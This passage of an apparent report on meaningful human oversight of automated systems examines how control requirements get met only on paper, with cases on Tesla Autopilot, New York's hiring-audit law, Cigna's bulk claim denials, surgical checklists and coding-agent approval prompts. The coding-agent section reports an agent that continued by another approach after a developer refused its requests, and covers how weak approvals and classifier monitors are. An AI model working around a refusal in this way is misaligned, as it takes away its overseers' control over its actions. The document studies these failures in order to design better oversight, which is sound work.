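Regulators and designers ask for explanations more readily than any other feature, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed them for the hiring software. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies to see whether participants ever found out if their decisions were right. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never received the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

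Studies that gave both explanations and feedback tended to show a gain over the better of human and AI (g = 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 0.48). Those with explanations but no feedback showed a clear loss (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other features of the studies that provided it could explain the difference. The positive estimate also rests on only 24 effect sizes.

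In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI outperformed people working alone by a larger margin when the AI gave explanations. But if the AI is better than the person, an explanation can improve her results simply by persuading her to follow the AI, even if she is no better at noticing its errors. A developer who wants to show that explanations support human control should therefore report how people do on the cases the software gets wrong.

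In hiring, feedback would be hard to provide. A manager can see how the people she hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Berger and colleagues note that learning suffers when feedback is late, noisy or missing. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not judge the AI's performance, or their own, because nobody told them how the decisions turned out. A firm could, at some cost, interview a random sample of the applicants the software rejects and use the results to train its managers.

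Feedback may not always be enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Berger and colleagues, however, analysed individual decisions from three studies and found that people came to rely more on a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. It may be easier to learn that a system is good than to learn when to reject its advice. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others, whose title reports that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a continuous control task. An explanation of weaknesses is closer to what an overseer needs than an explanation of why the software gave somebody 69 points.

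#### Training, time and authority

The pooled experiments provide little evidence about training because most gave participants none. Everyone in the driving study took the same four practice trips, so the study can't show what the practice contributed. The experiments also rarely vary the time people have, but the driving study shows that people facing the same fault on the same road can need different amounts of time depending on how the steering wheel behaves. A checklist item that gives a reviewer a minimum number of seconds per case should therefore also specify the interface.

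The 2024 analysis could not show whether having authority improves outcomes, because almost every experiment in it gave people the final decision. Dividing the work differently may help more than giving people more authority. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone, when each handled separate parts of a task. This is again a comparison between studies, so it does not establish a cause. In hiring, software could check whether applicants hold the required licences while people assess the interviews, so that nobody has to approve a score they cannot judge.

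### What a laboratory leaves out

An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature. The Delft researchers could attribute the faster reactions to the steering mode because the same people drove in both modes in random order. Neither interviews nor a product's safety record could have established this. The comparisons between studies by Berger and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues cannot isolate a feature in this way, and both groups ask for experiments that vary the features directly.

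Experiments exaggerate vigilance in some respects. The drivers had heard that the system might cause collisions, and it did go wrong on every automated trip, so they had good reason to watch. In an ordinary car, the software might go months without a serious error, and fourteen minutes in a simulator cannot reproduce months of having nothing to react to. Recruiters who judge twelve pairs of applicants likewise do not face the fatigue of reading hundreds of files or the habits formed over years in the job.

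Laboratory experiments also leave out most of the pressure on an overseer. The Joint Research Centre's participants could lose a few euros by choosing badly, but no supervisor asked them why they had disagreed with the software. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said that at work they saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. A doctor who risks her licence by ignoring a NarxCare score is under even more pressure, which no experimenter could ethically impose.

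Responsibility is harder to test than vigilance. An experiment can measure whether someone notices an error, acts on it or says she feels responsible, but whether blaming her would be fair is a moral judgement about her knowledge, her options and what she had agreed to. The driving study observed only the driver, so it did not try to measure whether anyone could trace an outcome back to the people who designed the car. The experiments therefore provide evidence mostly about ability and authority, some about compatible representations, and almost none about tracing.

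Organisations could reduce some of these gaps by running experiments at work. An employer could add invented applicants with known errors in their scores to its managers' normal workload, and remove them before any letters go out. This would measure how many errors managers catch when they are tired, busy and worried about their targets. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, and this one would be much harder to pass with a manual and a training certificate. But a manager who catches nine of ten planted errors may have no say over whether the company keeps using the software.

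## Deployed systems: how human control requirements are met on paper

An organisation that has to show people control its system needs something it can record, such as a hand on a steering wheel, a doctor's signature or a click on "approve". A person can really do any of these things without anyone being in control. Outside the laboratory, no experimenter plants faults to test whether the person notices them, so the record is often all a regulator sees.

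### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that stands in for something harder to observe. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

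Suppose a car checks whether its driver is paying attention by sensing whether she applies a small turning force to the wheel. In an invented example, 80 per cent of drivers are attentive at any moment. Attentive drivers pass 90 per cent of checks and inattentive drivers pass 30 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a driver who passes is attentive is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

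so the force is useful evidence. Now suppose the car sounds an alarm whenever it senses no force. Inattentive drivers learn to rest an arm on the wheel or tug it when they hear the alarm, until both groups pass 99 per cent of checks. The probability falls to 0.80, which is simply the share of attentive drivers. The sensor works as well as before, but passing the check has stopped being evidence of attention.

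Drivers can game a measure like this by deliberately defeating it, for instance by hanging a weight on the wheel. Their habits can also drift towards whatever keeps the alarm quiet, without anyone intending to defeat the check.

### Steering force as a stand-in for attention

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. For years its cars checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel.

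The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the 2016 crash in which the car did not recognise a white lorry. It found that during 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. In 2017 it concluded that monitoring the wheel in this way did not effectively keep drivers engaged. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told a company to stop selling a weight that drivers could clip to the wheel to silence the warnings.

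Tesla drivers could pass Autopilot's engagement check, even without a weight on the steering wheel to fool it, and still react too late to a hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Across 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. According to NHTSA, they crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

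This shows that inattentive drivers could meet the criteria, but not how many did, because NHTSA examined crashes and not ordinary trips. NHTSA also could not say how often cars on Autopilot crash, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy. Only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report involve an airbag deploying.

The investigation also found a problem with Autopilot's override. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, and if the driver steered hard enough, Autosteer switched off while the cruise control kept running. On the other cars that NHTSA tested, the lane assistance paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer without realising it, and 43 of these cars crashed within five seconds. A reviewer who asked only whether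 the driver could override the steering would have ticked the box for all the cars NHTSA tested.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It described the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement at all times. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks outside controlled-access highways, and suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising it. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla assured owners that the recall would not disable Autosteer.

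Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla and its drivers both gained from the weak check because it interrupted a comfortable system less often, but the people in the cars ahead had no say in it.

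A better measure would have closed part of the gap. In 2021, the American Automobile Association tested driver monitoring in four cars, including a Tesla. Systems that watched the driver's face with a camera warned a distracted driver about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than systems that relied on the steering wheel. When the test drivers tried to cheat, they could stay distracted for a little over two minutes with a camera and about five and a half with a wheel sensor. The test did not measure crashes. Cameras are not enough, because a driver can look at a lorry without taking it in. Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers with a camera, and it has been involved in fatal collisions in which neither the car nor the driver responded to a visible obstacle.

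### What 99 Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used interviews with 103 Tesla owners to study the two conditions of MHC in everyday driving. The drivers had used Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving, which also works on city streets. Most came from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the testers partly for their safety scores, so the interviewees may have been more enthusiastic and careful than other owners.

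To assess tracking, the researchers examined four safety features, including emergency braking and blind spot monitoring. They asked whether each feature behaved as Tesla's website described and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. Whenever a feature failed to do what Tesla had promised, the driver was dissatisfied. But drivers were sometimes dissatisfied with features that worked as described. One car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles, and another warned of collisions with cars far ahead. Both features would have passed a test against the manufacturer's specification, although neither responded to the driver's reasons.

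The drivers' feelings would not have been a reliable test either. In an earlier paper on the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) counted 54 occasions on which drivers described accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane as safe, including 13 when the car had not done what the driver wanted. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot over the pedal, ready to override sudden braking, and another because he thought the car drove better than he did. On all 37 occasions when drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to follow their reasons. So a complaint is good evidence that tracking has failed, but satisfaction is weaker evidence that it has succeeded. The counts depend on a keyword search, which would have missed drivers who described the same things in other words.

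Suryana and colleagues took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions to drivers. They assessed whether drivers said they stayed alert and kept their hands on the wheel (which the researchers classified as knowledge), whether drivers were ready to correct the car, and whether drivers accepted responsibility. They found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and that tracing also varied with drivers' confidence and the driving mode.

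These criteria have the same weakness as the steering sensor, because having your hands on the wheel does not show that you understand what the car can do. The researchers chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow it to lie with anyone who designs or uses the system. Their study could therefore find that a driver fell short of her duties, but not that an engineer should have been held accountable instead. The researchers cite a warning that blaming drivers for design failures is ethically questionable. Interviewing Tesla's engineers about what they knew of drivers' habits would have tested tracing more directly.

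### Using human discretion to avoid the law

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with bias in hiring, but its scope depends on how much control people have. Since 2023, employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

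*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted "substantially assist" narrowly in its rules. The law applies if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

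In the hiring scenario, the software rejects applicants below the passing score, so the law would probably apply. But the employer could drop the passing score and tell its managers to give the software's rating the same weight as the CV and the references. It would then no longer need an audit, even if the managers kept inviting the same people as before.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. They call this "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

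The audits measure an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law does not require an employer to act on that result. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain this, since a company with a worse ratio could decide that the law did not apply to it.

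Even an honest audit may miss the bias that applicants face. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor must examine only the software or the whole decision process, including the managers. Experiments on recruiters suggest that this matters, since people added their own biases when they worked with software designed to be fair.

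In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, but rejected applicants can hardly complain about software they were never told about.

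Employers avoided the cost of an audit and the risk that a rejected applicant would use a bad ratio in court. Those whose software fell outside the definition can fairly reply that they obeyed the law as written. A better checklist item could close much of the gap by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement naming the software and the reason for any exemption it claims. A regulator could then distinguish exempt employers from those that had ignored the law. A statement could still be false, but an inspector would have a specific claim to check.

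### Signing claim denials in bulk

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary, many state laws and insurance plans require a doctor to make or review the decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed off on claims in batches of 50 without opening the files.

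Every denial had a doctor's name on it, so Cigna formally met the requirement. The company saved doctors' time and avoided payments, and it estimated in its own documents that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Cigna replied that the reports misrepresented a simple tool for paying doctors faster, that the tool did not use AI, and that nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients had already received the treatment, but some had to pay for it.

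Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. UnitedHealth faces a similar case in Minnesota about nH Predict, software that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say that the company used it to override doctors, although its plans had promised that clinical staff would decide. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. Both rulings decided only whether the cases could continue, not what the insurers had done.

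Legislators responded by specifying what the doctor must do. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

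These laws rule out signing fifty denials with one click. An insurer could still have its doctors open each file for only ten seconds, as an employer could under California's rules on automated decisions. Reporting the average time per denial would have exposed Cigna's practice, since the 1.2 seconds came from its own records. But if regulators set a minimum time, doctors could leave files open while they did something else. An insurer would find it harder to satisfy a regulator who sent a random sample of denials to independent doctors and compared their decisions with its own, because it could pass only if most of its denials were right. Passing would show that the denials were sound, but not that anybody had reviewed them.

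### Approving an agent's actions by habit

AI coding agents write software and take actions on a developer's computer, such as running commands or deleting files, and many ask for permission first. A checklist could fairly record this as human approval of every risky action, but figures published in 2026 suggest that the approval often means little.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. These figures alone are weak evidence that users review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous.

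Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

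Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. But it would take a great deal of extra care to turn 13.6 per cent into effective control, and the decline over a session fits what other researchers have found. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review does not reveal what an agent did along the way, such as reading a file that contains passwords. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The reason is unclear from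 the survey, but the finding suggests that awareness training may not fix the habit.

Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not reveal what the action would do. For example, someone who approves a request to run a setup script approves whatever code is inside it.

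A refusal does not always stop an agent. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the developer could not tell whether it was still within the limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while leaving the action possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. An approval log does not show which of the two was in place.

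Quick approval benefits both vendors and users because the work goes faster. Vendors can also point out that the user approved the command, although Anthropic does not make this argument. It acknowledges that constant prompts place the burden on users and cause fatigue, and proposes letting a classifier approve safe actions and block dangerous ones. It admits that the classifier makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which agents had exceeded what users authorised. Anthropic said that using the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, and did not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of critical systems.

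The classifier might improve tracking, because it compares each action with what the user asked for. It helps less with tracing. If it lets through a command that wipes a database, the user will not have seen the command, and the engineers who built the classifier will not have known about the database. Tracing would require somebody who understands these risks to decide beforehand which actions the agent must never take.

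Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree more often about how to do a task than about whether to run a command. A vendor could find out by planting a dangerous step in some of the plans, as Anthropic did with the commands.

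### The person who takes the blame

In 2009, an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this accident to describe how people can wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over an automated system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

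A responsibility gap exists when nobody can rightly be blamed for what a system does. A checklist item that requires a named person to be responsible for the system may fill that gap by creating a moral crumple zone, in which the wrong person is blamed or someone takes more than her share of the blame.

In Arizona in 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The human operator in the driver's seat, who was there to intervene if necessary, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the software did not warn the operator in time. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in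 2019 not to charge the company. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The safety board named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause of the crash. But it also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with complacency, which is a predictable effect of supervising a car that usually drives well. Uber benefited legally from having someone in the seat. A better requirement would have had Uber show, in tests with planted hazards, that its operators still reacted in time after hours of uneventful driving. If they had not, the company would have known before the crash that it could not rely on the operator as the safeguard.

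Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar criticism of public policy. Green reviewed 41 policies that required some form of human oversight: some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials had discretion, and some demanded meaningful human input. Governments use such policies to justify algorithms that would otherwise seem too risky. Green finds that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies assume, so the algorithms remain permitted even though the required oversight does not work. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that these policies allow agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability".

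Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the clerk overseeing the algorithm. A flawed overseer may still catch some errors, which supports oversight as an extra precaution but does not justify relying on it. An agency could also produce the evidence as another formality, which is a reason to let someone independent run the tests.

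Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a seller or commentator uses a phrase like "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its possible downsides. They see legal incentives for it. The EU's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems that way even if the person did very little. Whether UnitedHealth's defence is humanwashing or an accurate description depends on whether the plaintiffs are right about how its staff used nH Predict.

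### Gaming or drift

It is often hard to tell whether someone who met a requirement only on paper did so deliberately. The clearest gaming in these cases was by drivers who hung weights on their steering wheels. Most inattentive drivers probably just lost focus gradually, as did the developers who approved their fiftieth prompt. Developers who switch prompts off are not gaming the requirement, since they do not pretend to review the actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the checks.

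Somebody deliberately designed Cigna's bulk sign-off process so that doctors could deny fifty claims at once. The lawsuit is partly about whether its purpose was to evade the duty to review claims or to process simple ones quickly. Under New York's law, outsiders can't tell why an employer has posted nothing on its website. The employer may have carefully concluded that it is exempt, changed its procedures to become exempt, or never heard of the law.

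Gaming and drift need different remedies. Inspections and penalties work against gaming, but penalties do little for a driver whose attention drifts without her noticing. The manufacturer has to change the design so that the car detects the lapse sooner and can stop safely. A company that treats drift as misconduct punishes tired people for a predictable effect of the job, which is how moral crumple zones arise. If it mistakes gaming for drift, it keeps redesigning warnings for people who are looking for ways around them.

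Drift can also become a decision once a company knows about it. Tesla may not have foreseen in 2015 how drivers would respond to the steering check, but it knew after the safety board's 2017 report that the check did not keep them engaged. The recall came six years after that report. Tesla had added other checks by then, including one that uses a cabin camera in some cars, but NHTSA still found the controls inadequate across all versions of the hardware. What a company knew, and when, is better evidence of its responsibility than whether drivers had their hands on the wheel.

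Planted errors would have exposed most of these failures, but Goodhart's law applies to them too. If an insurer paid bonuses for catching planted claims, its doctors would learn what planted claims look like and approve or refuse the rest as quickly as before. To keep the test useful, the people running it would have to change the errors regularly and draw them from real mistakes.

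## Checklists in surgery, auditing and corporate compliance

Planted errors show whether an insurer's doctors catch mistakes, but not whether patients end up better off. Hospitals can measure the effect of a safety requirement more directly, because they count infections and deaths. Since 2009, surgical teams around the world have adopted a checklist for each operation. Buissonniere (2019) reports in *Checking in on the Checklist* that almost 90 per cent of operating rooms in highly developed countries had adopted it within ten years. Researchers still disagree about whether it saves lives. Auditors and corporate compliance departments have used formal checks for even longer, but the effects of those checks are harder to measure.

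### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

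Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from a university hospital in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the rate of major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Because the study compared earlier patients with later ones, other changes between the two periods could look like effects of the checklist. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this.

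They also measured whether staff took six of the safety steps, and the results did not closely match the changes in complications. In one hospital, staff took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. In another, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, the largest drop of all, although no patient received all six steps in either period. Staff there began giving antibiotics on time to 96 per cent of patients, up from 30 per cent, but did not record a proper airway assessment for anyone, so an inspector who accepted only complete forms would have seen no progress.

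The checklist may have helped the first hospital by making people talk, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings. Part of the improvement could also be a Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them. Complications fell by a similar amount whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the staff knew about the study either way.

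### The mandate in Ontario

In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted one.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
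| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How staff learned the checklist | Local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | Usually some education, but no required team training |
| Evidence that staff used it | Researchers' data on six steps | Hospitals' own reports, 98% or higher after June 2010 |

The fall in deaths in Ontario could have been due to chance. The odds of dying after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none, but not with the near-halving of deaths in the pilot hospitals.

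Supporters of the checklist objected that most of the Ontario operations were day surgery, where few patients die, so the average could have obscured a benefit for seriously ill patients. But the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent among patients who stayed in hospital, and from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent among emergency patients. These are relative reductions of about 8 and 9 per cent, similar to the overall reduction.

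Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a reply by Bryce Taylor and three colleagues, makes stronger points about how hospitals used the checklist. Nobody audited the compliance figures, and the researchers measured outcomes within months, when many teams were still learning. Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalls surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. But the reply misreads a P value of 0.07 as 93 per cent confidence that 70 people had died for lack of a checklist. The value means only that, if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

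Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argue in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that almost nobody considered that the checklist itself might do little. Hospitals had long required several of its items, such as marking the site of the operation. Studies that look only at completed checklists are also biased, because teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. In a Dutch hospital, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations, and those patients did much better than the rest, though some of them would have done better anyway.

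*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) sets out both sides of that question. By then there had been one randomised trial, in which parts of two hospitals began using the checklist at different times. Complications fell but deaths did not fall significantly, and critics objected that the researchers had excluded patients whose teams did not comply. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in the state as a whole. In Scotland, where the health service supported its hospitals closely, deaths after surgery fell by 39 per cent, with no such change among patients who did not have an operation. Haynes and Gawande, who defended the checklist, accept that such studies may only identify teams that were able to improve, but reply that motivated teams still need tools.

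Reviews have not settled whether surgical checklists reduce harm to patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies and, as its title indicates, found uneven results. *Mobilizing or standing still?*, by Cristancho, Lingard and Mitchell, also describes mixed results in 25 highly cited papers. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covers 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial. The evidence suggests that requiring a checklist achieves little by itself, but that a checklist combined with training and local support may achieve a good deal. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the checklist from that of the support.

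### Boxes ticked before the first cut

Nancy Baxter, one of the researchers on the Ontario study, later helped investigate what nearly 100 per cent compliance could mean. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital for *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*. Nurses often ticked every box on the electronic compliance form before the surgeon had made a cut. Nurses told the researchers that teams never held the final debriefing, but the boxes for it were always ticked.

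The nurses knew that this broke their professional standards, but the system gave them reasons to do it. If a box was empty, the software could return the chart as an error weeks later, sometimes to a nurse who had not been in the room. Nurses could tick "no", but most did not see this as a real option. They were certifying the conduct of surgeons they had no authority over, some of whom were rude when questioned. The hospital only had to report a percentage to the province, which nobody audited, and one nurse said the form was "really only about having the boxes checked".

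*The ritualisation of the surgical safety checklist*, a companion paper by Facey, Baxter and colleagues, describes two rituals at the same hospital. Teams improvised the checklist itself, and the scripted paperwork then hid whatever they had left out. Observations from one hospital cannot show how common the practice is, but they do show how a hospital can report perfect compliance without anyone planning to deceive.

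### Audits and organisations that prepare for them

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a general version of this problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). An auditor cannot watch everything an organisation does, so she examines its internal system for controlling its work. Power calls this the control of control. The audit needs records, so the organisation writes procedures, sets targets and hires people to document them. It gradually reshapes itself to be auditable, and the auditor then certifies the system she helped to create.

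Power describes two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the paperwork separate from its real work, as the Canadian hospital did. In colonisation, the audit's requirements change the work itself, for example when academics choose research that will score well in an assessment. Failures rarely discredit auditing, because people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

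Power bases his account on his reading of British finance, public services, universities and medicine in the 1980s and 1990s. He did not compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones, so he can explain how auditing can become a ritual but not how often it does. Colonisation is still worth taking seriously when drawing up a checklist for meaningful human control. Suppose an auditor wants proof that managers can overrule hiring software, so the employer makes managers fill in a form each time they do. The forms would document every override, but the extra paperwork would give managers a new reason not to override the software.

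### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to civil rights legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it largely unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers adopted written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman's 1992 survey of 346 organisations traced how these structures spread. She argued that they let organisations show their commitment to the law while managers kept much of their freedom.

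In 2011, Edelman and several colleagues examined how judges treated these structures in 1,024 federal court opinions. Over time, judges became more likely to accept a policy or a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had complied, without asking whether it worked. They deferred most readily when the legal theory required them to assess something about the organisation they could not observe directly. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates help determine what it means. Published opinions cannot show how many of the structures were ineffective. Judges cannot directly observe human control either, so a court might well accept a training certificate and an override button as signs of it.

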